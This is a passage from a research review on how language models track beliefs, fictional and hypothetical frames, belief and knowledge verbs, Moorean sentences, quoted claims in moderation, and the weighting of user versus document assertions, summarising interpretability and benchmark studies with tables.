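In the study of belief, the router for Anna's belief and the router for reality were nearly perpendicular, and neither worked well in place of the other. Beliefs, times and hypotheses can still share a router, because the transfer experiment compared these non-actual frames with each other rather than with reality.

In the transfer experiment, each text has a real colour and one other colour. A signal meaning "choose the one that isn't real" would therefore work equally well for questions about Anna's belief and questions about yesterday. The model could still have a separate router for reality that switches the answer back to the real colour.

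Such a signal would not be enough for a text in which the cup is blue in reality, green in a painting and red in Anna's opinion. To answer a question about Anna's opinion, the model has to choose red over green, neither of which is the real colour. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two non-actual frames would separate in such a text.

### Frames inside frames

"Anna used to believe the cup was blue" places a belief in the past, and it can be true even if Anna now believes something different. Fauconnier holds that listeners build a nested space, such as the future inside Achilles's belief, with the same operation they use to build any other space. If models work similarly, a nested frame should use the existing value slot but need a new router.

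Steele and colleagues tested this mostly in instruction-tuned models with 7 billion parameters or more. At the colour word, a subspace trained on either the past or the present belief also controlled the other. At the question, the router for each belief changed every answer about that belief and none about the other. They found the same pattern in three other combinations.

| Nested frame | Slot transfer | Random subspace | Largest effect of the wrong router |
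|---|---|---|---|
| Past belief | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Painting of a photograph | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Photograph of a painting | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Painting inside a belief | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

These results are relevant to the cup with three colours. What Anna believes now and what she used to believe are both non-actual frames, but they have separate routers. So a single signal for "not real" can't explain everything, at least in these larger models.

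The evidence is more limited than the table suggests. The slot transfer for past beliefs comes from one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, although the separate routers also appeared in a smaller Qwen model and in OLMo-2. The model at first failed the questions about the nested frame in the painting of a photograph. The researchers had decided in advance to require 80 percent accuracy, so they had to fix the prompt before they could run the experiment.

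The method also can't show whether the router for "used to believe" combines a part for the past with a part for belief. This matters for frames that rarely or never appear in a model's training data. A model that can combine parts might handle a dream about a photograph of a painting on the first attempt, while one that learns each combination separately might not.

Before looking for routers, the researchers checked whether models could answer questions about such frames. A capable model was almost always right about what somebody "once said", "no longer believes" or "would believe" if the lights were on, and about what a painting "used to show". The exception was "might believe". When a text said that a person believes the cup is red but might believe it is blue, accuracy on the possible belief was only 0.04 to 0.62, and 40 to 96 percent of the weight went to the actual colour instead.

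Steele and colleagues conclude that the models treat the possible as actual. The wording of the test sentence may partly explain this result. In ordinary English, "Anna might believe the cup is blue" usually means that the speaker isn't sure what Anna believes, which is odd when the text has also stated that she believes it is red. People might hesitate too, and testing human readers would help show whether the fault is in the models or in the question. The probes could also read colours in the plain possibility frame about as well as in the others, so the difficulty doesn't extend to every use of possibility.

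### The colour a model reports and the conclusion it draws

Every question so far has asked for a colour. People also draw conclusions from what they read, and a model could in principle report one value while drawing conclusions from another.

To test this, Steele and colleagues wrote texts with a single frame and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Qwen2.5-3B applied the rule perfectly. The researchers then trained one subspace at the colour word to change the colour the model reported and another to change the person it named.

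| Model | Subspace trained on | Reported colour changed | Conclusion changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Colour | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Conclusion | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-3B | Colour | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Falcon3-3B | Conclusion | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Suppose the cup is blue and the intervention copies in red. Qwen then outputs red as the cup's colour but still assigns the cup to Anna, who is supposed to receive only blue and green things. The separation is much less clean in Falcon3, where changing the reported colour also changed about half of the conclusions. Pythia could not apply the rule, so its results provide no evidence either way.

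Both answers depend on the same colour word, but the model seems to use different features of it for each. The rule may account for part of this difference, because naming the right person requires only the colour's group (blue-green or red-brown). A subspace that carries only the group could therefore change the conclusion without specifying a particular colour. This would explain the 0.32 in Qwen, but not why changing the colour did not affect the conclusion.

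People who use interventions to control a model should know that a change that reliably alters what the model reports may not affect what it infers. Steele and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that a model's written explanation can fail to reflect the computation behind its answer. Their experiment shows that a model's reports and conclusions can disagree, but Qwen's agreed until the researchers intervened.

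The experiment used only one rule and one run per model, and none of its texts contained competing frames. A more revealing test would use a text about a cup that is blue in reality but green in a painting, and check whether a model that reports the real colour ever reasons from the painted one.

### Many objects and many frames

Four larger models, GPT-4.1, Claude, Gemini and Llama-70B, read a text that explicitly stated a real colour and a painted colour for each of eight objects. They answered all 16 questions correctly, without swapping colours between objects or frames.

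The models made errors when they had to derive the painted colours from a rule. With eight objects, the larger models' accuracy ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, while Llama-8B's was 0.31. Smaller models could remember stated colours but often failed to work out unstated ones. Keeping frames apart was therefore not the main difficulty in these tests.

A model seems to store a value it has derived in much the same place as a stated one. An earlier experiment found this for beliefs, and Steele and colleagues repeated it with hypotheticals and paintings in Qwen2.5-14B. In some cases the model could read the colour directly, and in others it had to work out which of two conditions, or which of two pictures, applied.

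| Frame | Transfer from stated to derived | Transfer from derived to stated |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Hypothesis | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Painting | 0.64 | 0.51 |

In all three frames, the subspaces for stated and derived values shared about three directions. The transfer is far from complete, and the lopsided result for hypotheses disappeared in Mistral-Small-24B, so it probably depends on the model. Derived values also had something in common across frames, since a subspace trained on derived beliefs controlled derived painted colours almost perfectly (0.996). Subspaces trained on stated values, by contrast, worked about equally well for stated and derived values in another frame. This comparison comes from one model.

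The researchers also varied the number of frames around one object. Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.95 with one frame, 0.85 with three and about 0.9 with four. Falcon3 was less accurate but also showed no steady decline. Pythia scored at chance throughout, so its results could not show a decline.

Steele and colleagues contrast this with memory for objects, which does have a limit. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) measured that limit by giving models a number of entities, each with an obligation, followed by distracting text and a question about one of them. Recall collapses beyond a certain number of pairs. For models with up to 3 billion parameters, the point halfway between a model's accuracy with one pair and guessing follows the formula

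K₅₀ = c · N^0.82,

where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Doubling the size of a model therefore raises its capacity by a factor of about 1.8.

I would not conclude from this contrast that frames have no such limit, because a test with only four frames can't detect a collapse at ten. Testing for one would require longer texts, such as a novel in which a dozen characters disagree about the same event.

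### What this means for the two accounts of frames

The results fit Fauconnier's account fairly well. A subspace trained on one kind of frame also largely controls the others, and nested frames reuse the same slot. The models also have no special mechanism for belief, which formal semantics often treats as a special case.

The evidence on belief comes from grouping the frames by meaning: belief with reported speech, hypothesis with possibility, the past with yesterday, and paintings with films and dreams. Probes transferred well within groups, with accuracies of 0.89 to 0.92, but much less well between them (0.53 to 0.76). Belief and hypothesis were at least as close as other pairs from different groups, whereas one might expect an unusually large gap between them if the models represented belief in a fundamentally different way. The method could detect gaps of 0.16 to 0.37 between groups,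 so a gap of that size around belief should have shown up. However, most groups contain only two frames, and frames with similar meanings also tend to use similar grammar, which could explain some of the grouping.

The frames share one mechanism only in the narrow sense that they share directions in activation space. They don't share all the parts of the model that turn those directions into an answer. In each of the three small models, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the painted colour were entirely different from the eight that contributed most to the real one. The heads for different non-actual frames overlapped only partly, and the amount of overlap varied between models.

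Fauconnier's theory also covers much more than selecting a colour. These texts do not test his rule about what a new space inherits from its parent, because they state both colours and leave nothing to inherit. A model could therefore pass every test here and still carry too much or too little from reality into a story.

These results are weaker evidence against formal semantics than the contest between the two accounts suggests. They count against the idea that different logics must have different mechanisms in a language model, but formal semantics doesn't depend on that idea. A theory of meaning doesn't require a separate store for every kind of sentence, so a model could keep Anna's beliefs and knowledge in the same format and still infer the real colour only from what she knows.

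These experiments did not test referential opacity, the feature of belief reports that most troubles logicians. Testing Fauconnier's explanation of it in a model would require texts that use two names for one thing and include a character who knows only one of them. Steele and colleagues always called the cup "the cup", so their results leave the logic of belief reports open.

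## How models read statements of belief and knowledge

In the experiments on Anna's cup, the text stated both colours. In ordinary writing, a reader often has to get the facts from a verb or from memory. In "Anna knows that the cup is red", the verb "knows" implies that the cup is red. "Anna believes that the earth is flat" doesn't give the earth's actual shape, so the reader supplies it from memory. A model therefore has to represent what each verb implies and also keep its own information about the world out of answers about somebody's opinion.

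### What the verbs imply

| Sentence | The cup | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Anna knows that the cup is red. | Red | Believes it is red |
| Anna doesn't know that the cup is red. | Red | Is unaware of it |
| Does Anna know that the cup is red? | Red, according to the person asking | Open |
| Anna believes (or thinks) that the cup is red. | Open | Believes it is red |
| Anna doesn't believe (or think) that the cup is red. | Open | Usually: believes it isn't red |
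| Does Anna believe (or think) that the cup is red? | Open | Open |
| Anna is pretending that the cup is red. | Usually not red | Is acting as if it were |
| Anna isn't pretending that the cup is red. | Open | Isn't playing, or means it seriously |

The inferences in the second and third rows are defaults that a speaker can cancel, as in "Anna doesn't know that the cup is red, because it isn't."

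Some of these verbs work differently in the first person. Someone who says "I know that the cup is red" vouches for the colour. "I believe that the cup is red" can report a state of mind, but in conversation it is more often a cautious claim about the cup, so a friend who replies "No, it's blue" has understood the speaker correctly.

Linguists classified such inferences long before anyone tested chatbots on them. *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* (2017) builds on work by Saurí and Pustejovsky, who picked out verbs such as "suspect" and "affirm" because they introduce a new source, the person who suspects or affirms something. Such a verb determines how factual an event is for that person (its value in a belief frame) and, separately, for the author of the sentence (its value in the reality frame).

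Whether a sentence implies that the clause after a verb is true depends on the surrounding grammar as well as the verb, so a list of factive verbs isn't enough to predict it. *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models* (2018) gives the example of "remember". "Jo didn't remember that Bo left" implies that Bo left, while "Bo didn't remember to leave" implies that he stayed. The CommitmentBank (2019) uses naturally occurring text and records how committed people thought the speaker was to the truth of the clause after the verb. Jiang and de Marneffe used it that year to test existing systems. In the question from their title, "Do you know that Florence is packed with visitors?", the person asking takes the crowds for granted, but would not if the verb were "think".

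"Think" can also hint that a claim is false. Some linguists hold that saying "John thinks the book is in the box", rather than "knows", weakly implies that the book is somewhere else. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models and 613 people for this effect. In their stories somebody moves an object, with or without John seeing it. The last sentence stops just before the location and uses either a verb of belief ("John thinks the book is in the") or an action ("John looks for the book in the"). On average, both models and people favoured the old, wrong location more after "thinks" than after "looks for". The human effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range, and larger models tended to show a stronger effect. Models can apparently learn this hint from the statistics of text, where "X thinks" often introduces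 something doubtful.

### When a user states a false belief

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) built a test called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation). Its 13,000 questions span 13 tasks and use true and false statements from ten subject areas.

In one item, a user writes "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" and then asks "Do I believe that" followed by the same claim, which is false. The options are yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is yes, because the user has just stated the belief. The answer is also yes if James holds the belief and the question is whether James believes it. The claim's falsity matters only if the question is whether the claim is true, in which case the accepted answers are no and undeterminable.

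In the 2024 results, models confirmed 92.1 percent of true first-person beliefs and 54.4 percent of false ones. Accuracy was 80.7 percent for other people's beliefs. The team published a larger study of 24 models in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. Nature Asia's summary, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), gives one set of averages for models released before GPT-4o (May 2024) and another for GPT-4o and its successors.

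| Measure | Older models | GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Reduction for false beliefs, first person ("I believe") | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Reduction for false beliefs, third person ("Mary believes") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The later models were much better at recognising false statements and almost stopped making mistakes about Mary, but they improved very little with "I believe". Some news coverage, such as Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, wrongly reported that the models had failed to correct users' false beliefs. In fact, the models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

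The same thing can happen in ordinary conversation. James Zou, one of the researchers, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 percent of their brains, then asks it what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT asks for clarification and explains that the 10 percent figure is a myth.

KaBLE also tests "know", but the results are less conclusive. Models verified true statements more accurately after "I know that" (92.1 percent) than without it (85.7 percent). Suzgun and colleagues interpret this as relying too much on surface cues, but "know" is factive, so a reader who understood the verb should also find the statement more credible. False statements after "I know" could help distinguish these explanations, but KaBLE has no definitively correct answer for them.

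Other questions nest one claim of knowledge inside another, as in "James knows that Mary knows that *p*", where *p* is any statement. If this is true, *p* must be true, because the factive inference applies twice. In the standard logic of knowledge, James must also know *p*, since *p* is true in every world compatible with what he knows. A real person might not draw that conclusion, so KaBLE accepts both "yes" and "undeterminable" on whether James knows *p*. Models often correctly confirmed that Mary knows *p*, but did much worse on whether *p* is true and whether James knows it.

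### Newer models and other verbs

The 24 models included OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek's R1, Gemini 2 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all now from earlier generations. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, repeated the first-person task on ten open models, including four from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family. The table shows how often seven of them correctly confirmed a belief introduced by "I believe". In the last column, the prompt also stated that the model's job was not to check facts.

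| Model | True claims | False claims | False claims, no fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 79% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

Newer models are not reliably better at this. Three of the four Qwen 3.5 models confirmed at most about a third of the false beliefs, while the older Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, confirmed 79 percent. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models, and there seems to be no published retest of the 2026 ones.

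They also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was higher for true claims than for false ones by 28 percentage points with "believe", 49 with "am certain" and 50 with "vaguely remember". The five largest models did well when users said they were 0 to 80 percent confident. At 100 percent, the models' accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points, while their accuracy on true claims hardly changed.

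With "I seriously doubt that", the difference reversed, and models were 14 points more accurate when the claim was false. This makes sense if a model is judging whether the user's attitude is correct, because it would then answer yes when the user doubts a false claim and no when the user doubts a true one.

### Confusion or a different question

The failure has two possible explanations. A model may be unable to separate what somebody believes from what is true, so its answers about the belief depend on the facts. Or it may be able to separate the two but treat the question as a request to check the claim, perhaps because its developers trained it to correct users.

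The results for Mary count against a general inability to separate belief from fact. A model with that problem should fail for her too, yet the later models in the 2025 study almost never did. The first-person question is also odd. People rarely need to be told what they have just said they believe, so a listener might reasonably take "Do I believe that?" to mean "Am I right?" Some models explicitly misinterpreted it this way. When a user supposed that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, Gemma 3 12B wrote that the question asks whether the statement is true, then listed the errors and answered no.

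An experiment can separate the explanations by changing only what a model takes its job to be. If the model can't keep belief and fact apart, telling it not to check the facts shouldn't help much. If it is answering the wrong question, the instruction should largely cure it. Nguyen and Salim ran this experiment with three instructions, all of which mentioned "the user's stated belief". For false claims after "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", average accuracy was:

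- 48.3 percent with no extra instruction
- 37.2 percent when the model had to check the facts first
- 56.8 percent when it could choose whether to check them
- 80.7 percent when it was not supposed to check them

The models' written reasoning fits this pattern. In about 43 percent of a sample of 9,000 reasoning texts, the models checked the claim. When the claim was false, they answered correctly 25.1 percent of the time if they had checked it and 75.8 percent of the time if they had not.

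Most of the failure therefore looks like answering a different question. But the result for compulsory fact-checking is awkward for the simplest version of this view. Those prompts also stated that the question was about the user's belief, and a model that had merely misread the question should have been able to check the claim, find it false and still answer yes. Instead, accuracy fell. Once a model has written that a claim is false, this seems to influence its answer about the belief as well. (Some models may have assumed that an instruction to check facts meant that the facts should affect the answer.)

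Another limitation of the experiment is that the correct answer is always yes, so telling a model to stop checking facts might just make it more agreeable. Nguyen and Salim changed the order of the options and got similar results, which rules out a preference for the first option but not a preference for "yes". A stronger test, which they leave for later work, would include questions such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?"

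Another experiment did control for agreeableness. It reduced the model's attention to the claim while the model wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on false beliefs from 59 to 71 percent. The model's accuracy at judging whether the same false claims were true fell only from 83 to 80 percent, so it had not simply started saying yes to everything. None of the other nine models improved more than slightly, and one got worse.

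These results don't show that training models to correct users caused the failure. All ten models had already received instruction training. Testing the cause would require comparing each model with its base version, or training two copies of a model that differ only in how often their training examples correct a user, and Nguyen and Salim did neither.

Models also correct users inconsistently. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often mix agreement with correction when they respond to a user's false assertion, which makes the correction easy to miss. They object less when a user asks for information than when the user asks them to verify a claim. This difference was smallest in Qwen 3.5, so the Qwen family corrects users most consistently, and it also includes three of the four models that did worst at confirming false beliefs. A habit of correcting users could explain that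 poor performance, but the link is only suggestive because the two studies used different tasks.

The explanation affects the remedy. Training models to be more cautious, as a researcher, Dr Coll, suggested in The Independent, would do little for a model that already checks facts carefully when nobody asked it to. Telling a model not to check facts works much better, but would be a poor permanent setting for an assistant because it could also suppress corrections that users need.

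### Asserting something and denying that one believes it

In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed how strange it sounds to state a fact and deny believing it in the same sentence, as in "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The sentence isn't a contradiction, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. A narrator can say the same kind of thing about someone else without any oddity, as in "The cup is red, but Anna doesn't believe that it is." Speakers can also say it about their own past ("It was raining, but I didn't believe it") or suppose, for the sake of argument, that it is raining and they don't believe it.

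The usual explanation is that people present themselves as believing what they assert. Asserting the first half of Moore's sentence therefore implies a belief that the second half denies. Because the conflict is between the act of asserting the first half and the content of the second, it disappears when the speaker isn't asserting anything, for example when reading a line aloud.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise this. They gave 12 models, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and Claude Haiku 5.5, three sentences about each of 200 facts: a sensible one ("The side gate is closed, but that's okay"), a Moorean one ("… but I don't believe that") and a contradiction ("… but it isn't"). The models judged whether it made sense for a speaker to say each one sincerely. They usually ranked the Moorean sentence between the other two, as people do. The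 only exception was Claude Haiku 5.5 when it reasoned in writing before answering.

Rewording the second half of the sentence, or inserting other material before it, did not generally make the sentence more acceptable to the models, so they hadn't just memorised a bad phrase. They also respond to whether Robin is asserting or reading. In another version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet because a teacher has asked her to, then adds "but I don't believe that" as her own comment. This raised acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points with written reasoning and 40 without it, while acceptance of the sensible sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

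### A remembered rule

A model could reach these judgements by working out what Robin must believe, or by recalling that philosophers consider such sentences odd. To distinguish these possibilities, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical account of how speakers and listeners reason about each other. One example is the sentence "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is", considered in four situations.

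| Robin's situation | Is the sentence true? | Can she sensibly say it? |
|---|---|---|
| The skywalk is safe, and she has checked and believes it. | No | No |
| It is safe, but she has no evidence and no opinion. | Yes | No |
| Inspections show that it is safe, but the drop frightens her into believing it isn't. | Yes | Yes |
| It is unsafe and she believes so, but she is reading "The skywalk is safe" aloud from notes. | No | Yes |

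Truth gives the wrong answer in the second and fourth situations. The framework therefore needs a *norm*, a rule about what a speaker may say. Under a *justification norm*, people may assert only what their evidence supports. Under a *belief norm*, they may assert only what they believe. Neither norm restricts someone who is reading aloud. If *u* is a sentence and *s* a situation, the probabilities for a speaker S and a listener L are

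S(*u* | *s*) ∝ A(*s*, *u*) / N(*u*)

L(*s* | *u*) ∝ P(*s*) · S(*u* | *s*)

A is 1 if the norm allows the sentence in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. N is the number of situations in which the sentence is true, so speakers prefer sentences that rule out more. P is how likely the situation was to begin with. In the fourth situation, for example, Robin may say "The skywalk is safe", which is true in three situations, or the whole Moorean sentence, which is true in two. Their weights are 1/3 and 1/2, which normalize to probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60.

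The second formula implies that a listener who hears a sentence should rule out any situation in which the speaker would never say it. To test this, Zheng and colleagues expanded the list to 12 situations and asked each model two sets of questions: what Robin would say in each situation, and which situation she was probably in when she said a given sentence.

As speakers, most models followed the belief norm. They predicted that the frightened Robin would say the skywalk is *not* safe, despite the inspections, and would never say the Moorean sentence. As listeners, the same models treated the Moorean sentence as evidence that she might be in that situation. When the models wrote out their reasoning, the listeners in each model family accepted 27 to 58 percent of the situations that the speakers in that family had ruled out. Without written reasoning, they accepted 2 to 34 percent.

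This mismatch is weaker evidence than it first appears. A listener who hears something unexpected still has to explain it, and can sensibly guess that the speaker is frightened and trusts the inspections but not her own footing, even if the listener would never talk that way. The study has no human results for this part, so people might show the same mismatch.

The reasoning texts are more direct evidence that the models used a remembered rule. Qwen 3.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 named Moore in more than 89 percent of their texts. When the sentence came with no context, 70 percent of all the texts cited the paradox, or the principle that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. In the skywalk and reading cases, models mostly accepted the sentence by reinterpreting it, for instance by reading the first half as a report of what the notes contain. None of the 1,741 texts derived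 what Robin could assert from her evidence and beliefs. Zheng and colleagues caution that written reasoning doesn't always reflect the computation behind an answer. Also, another language model sorted the texts into types.

Applying a known principle is a reasonable way to judge a sentence, and "sincere assertion implies belief" gives the right result when Robin is reading aloud. The problem arises when a model applies the principle without accounting for the speaker's situation. In the skywalk case, Claude Haiku 5.5 cited the principle every time and rejected Robin's sentence about half the time, although Robin had good evidence for the first part of the sentence and was being honest in the second.

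## How models handle quoted claims and claims attributed to a source

When Robin read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet, models generally accounted for the possibility that Robin wasn't vouching for it. Journalists, historians and people arguing online also repeat claims without vouching for them, often in the same paragraph as their own claims, so readers have to distinguish the two.

### What a reporter vouches for

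Suppose a cup is blue, Ben says "The cup is green", and Carla reports this. Whether she quotes or paraphrases him, she vouches only that he made the claim, not that the cup is green. A fact-checker who marks "green" as an error in Carla's text is blaming her for Ben's mistake.

A language model can go wrong with Carla's report in three ways:

- It can lose track of who said what, for example by attributing the claim to Anna.
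- It can know that Ben said it but be swayed by him, and answer "green" to a question about the real cup.
- It can make the fact-checker's error when it assesses Carla's text.

Each failure requires a different question to detect it: who made the claim, what colour the cup is, or whether Carla wrote anything false. Most studies include only one of these questions.

### Labelling events by source

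FactBank (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009) is a collection of texts labeled for how factual each event is according to each source. In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) explain the labels with the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers."

| Event | According to the author | According to Trurit Inc. |
|---|---|---|
| The company's statement | Happened | No label |
| The phasing out | Unknown | True |

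Much of the later research used only the author's column, as *Neural models of factuality* (2018) did. With that column alone, researchers can test whether a system labels the phasing out as unconfirmed, but not whether it identifies who claims it.

Murzaku and Rambow tested seven language models, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on both the author's view and the views of other sources. The models had to list every combination of source, event and label in a sentence. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it found, up to a maximum of 100 percent. The models did better when a smaller trained model picked out the events first. The best F1 was 78.9 percent for the author's view and 25.3 percent for the views of other sources.

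The researchers sorted the errors that R1, the best model on other sources, made there:

| Error | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong source | 123 |
| Missed event | 77 |
| Event that FactBank does not label | 73 |
| Wrong label | 53 |

In many of the wrong-source errors, R1 named the author instead of the person or company the author was reporting on. This is the clearest evidence here of a model confusing sources. But the scoring required exact matches, and FactBank has conventions that an ordinary reader wouldn't guess, such as recording "Inc." as the source when the text says "Trurit Inc." The researchers used GPT-4o to convert the models' answers to this format, but some mismatches may remain. Sources that appear as pronouns, such as "it", also caused errors. The score of 25 percent may therefore understate how often the model would identify the speaker correctly if someone simply asked.

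The wrong labels are fewer but more informative. In "Mary offered to buy an apple", the purchase should be labeled unknown, because she may not have bought the apple. Models tended to label such events as true or probable, treating the content of an offer as evidence about what actually happened.

### Counterspeech that repeats what it opposes

Moderation software that mistakes a report for an assertion can remove posts that challenge hateful or false statements. Such posts, known as counterspeech, often have to repeat the statements they challenge, as in "The claim that the vaccine is an experimental gene therapy is inaccurate." A filter triggered by "experimental gene therapy" will remove this correction along with the original claim.

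Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, measured how often models confuse mentioning harmful language with using it. They counted attributing a statement to somebody else as mention, along with talking about a word. Their data paired harmful statements with replies, and each reply shared an average of 3.4 consecutive words with its statement. When asked whether a text used or mentioned the harmful language, GPT-4 wrongly classified 20.0 percent of the replies to hate speech and 23.4 percent of the replies to misinformation as use. It wrongly classified about 4 percent of the harmful statements as mention.

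GPT-4 did better when it only had to decide whether a text was harmful. It wrongly flagged 8.9 percent of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2 percent of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. It often judged a reply correctly even when it mistook mentioned language for use, but the two errors were related. It wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the replies it had mistaken for use, compared with 4.5 percent of the others.

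Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25.0 percent of those with quotation marks and 9.8 percent of those without. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote word for word when the original is especially severe, so the quotation marks may simply come with stronger language. GPT-4 was also more likely to make errors on replies about vaccines and mRNA, and less likely to on replies with words such as "fake" and "lying", perhaps because those words make the writer's disagreement obvious.

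The researchers then gave GPT-4 a definition of use and mention, some solved examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Errors on replies to hate speech fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent, and errors on replies to misinformation fell from 10.2 to 4.2 percent. Detection of real hate speech fell only from 80.0 to 77.6 percent. GPT-4 could evidently make most of these distinctions but did not always do so unprompted. Similarly, the models that Nguyen and Salim tested handled beliefs better once it was clear that the task was not to check facts.

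GPT-4 is now several generations old. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, report that a recent model made no errors on 416 short texts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. The set includes 72 pairs of sentences that use the same slur, once abusively and once in a sentence condemning it. The best of five simple classifiers, which mainly count words and word fragments, labeled both sentences correctly in 82 percent of the pairs. Its only errors were abusive sentences that it failed to flag.

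The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because the texts come from templates and the labels miss part of the distinction. In the paper's main example, the sentence labelled as abuse translates as "She was called" followed by the slur, while the harmless one says that it is wrong to call a woman that. But the first sentence can also be a report from a witness or the woman's friend. To label the pair correctly, a model has to treat a sentence that can be a neutral report as abuse, and treat as harmless only the sentence that openly condemns the slur. A better test would add reports in which the writer takes no side.

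Explaining the distinction to a model also has limits. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, audited eight language-model systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed. They found that explicit definitions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. A reply usually contains some sign that its writer disagrees with the original, but whether a slur is friendly or hostile can depend on who is speaking, which a short post often doesn't reveal and a definition can't supply.

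Gligorić and colleagues warn that their remedy could make moderation too lenient, letting through harmful posts that take the form of counterspeech. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, has a category for this error.

### Weighing a user against a document

A question-answering system often receives claims from its user and from documents it has looked up, and either may contradict what it learned in training. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, measured the influence of all three sources on 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They used 1,221 commonsense questions and 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection, all multiple-choice.

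Each model first answered a question with no help, then answered it again after reading a right or wrong claim from a user, a document or both. For a question about where a revolving door also serves as a security measure, the user's claim was "The answer is bank, I assume" and the document's was "The answer is bank, documents say."

To estimate the influence of each source, the researchers fitted the equation

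log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β_P P + δ_U U + β_U U U⁺ + δ_D D + β_D D D⁺,

where p is the probability of a correct answer and p / (1 − p) is the odds. P is 1 if the model was right without help and 0 otherwise. U and D are 1 if the user or the document makes a claim, and U⁺ and D⁺ are 1 if that claim is right. A correct claim from the user therefore multiplies the odds by e^(δ_U + β_U), compared with no claim from the user. The *user-to-document ratio* divides this multiplier by the one for the document:

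ratio = e^(δ_U + β_U) / e^(δ_D + β_D)

A ratio below 1 means correct documents help the model more than correct users do. For GPT-4o-mini on the commonsense questions, the multipliers were about 12.1 for the user and 18.4 for the document, a ratio of 0.66.

The models favoured documents over users (a ratio below 1) in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set, and the average ratio was 0.895. Training after the initial stage seems to strengthen this preference. The average for the Llama models fell from 1.19 to 0.85, so they went from favouring users to favouring documents.

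The difference between the sources almost disappeared when the claims were worded more naturally. In this version, the user wrote that a revolving door "also serves as a security measure at a bank, from what I recall", and the same statement appeared in the document with "according to recent findings".

| Questions | Form of the claim | Odds multiplier for the model's own knowledge | User-to-document ratio |
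|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Bare answer | 25.65 | 0.85 |
| Commonsense | Answer in context | 13.70 | 0.97 |
| GSM8K | Bare answer | 14.69 | 0.84 |
| GSM8K | Answer in context | 12.04 | 0.99 |

Li and colleagues suggest that a relevant, natural sentence is more persuasive and obscures the words that identify its source. This is plausible, but the users' wording may also explain part of the change. On the commonsense questions, users who gave bare answers said they "assume" or "reckon", while those who gave answers in context often said "I've seen" or "I've observed", which sounds like first-hand evidence. The GSM8K results are more convincing because users reported a calculation in both versions. An average close to 1 could also result from some models favouring users and others favouring documents.

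A model may have a ratio of 1 because it doesn't track who made the claim, or because it correctly identifies the user as the source but gives the claim the same weight as a document. The researchers never asked the models to name the source, so their study measures only the sources' influence. Asking "Who said that the answer is a bank?" after each question would help separate these two failures.

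The ratio also covers only correct claims, so Li and colleagues used two further measures to test whether models can tell correct claims from wrong ones. The *correct adherence rate* is how often a model keeps its right answer when a source asserts a wrong one. The *correct deference rate* is how often it replaces its wrong answer with the right one that a source asserts. Average adherence was 0.31 to 0.41, depending on the source and questions, while average deference was 0.78 to 0.90. Most models therefore usually accepted the source's claim, whether it was right or wrong. They abandoned right answers somewhat more often when the wrong claim came from a document than when it came from a user.

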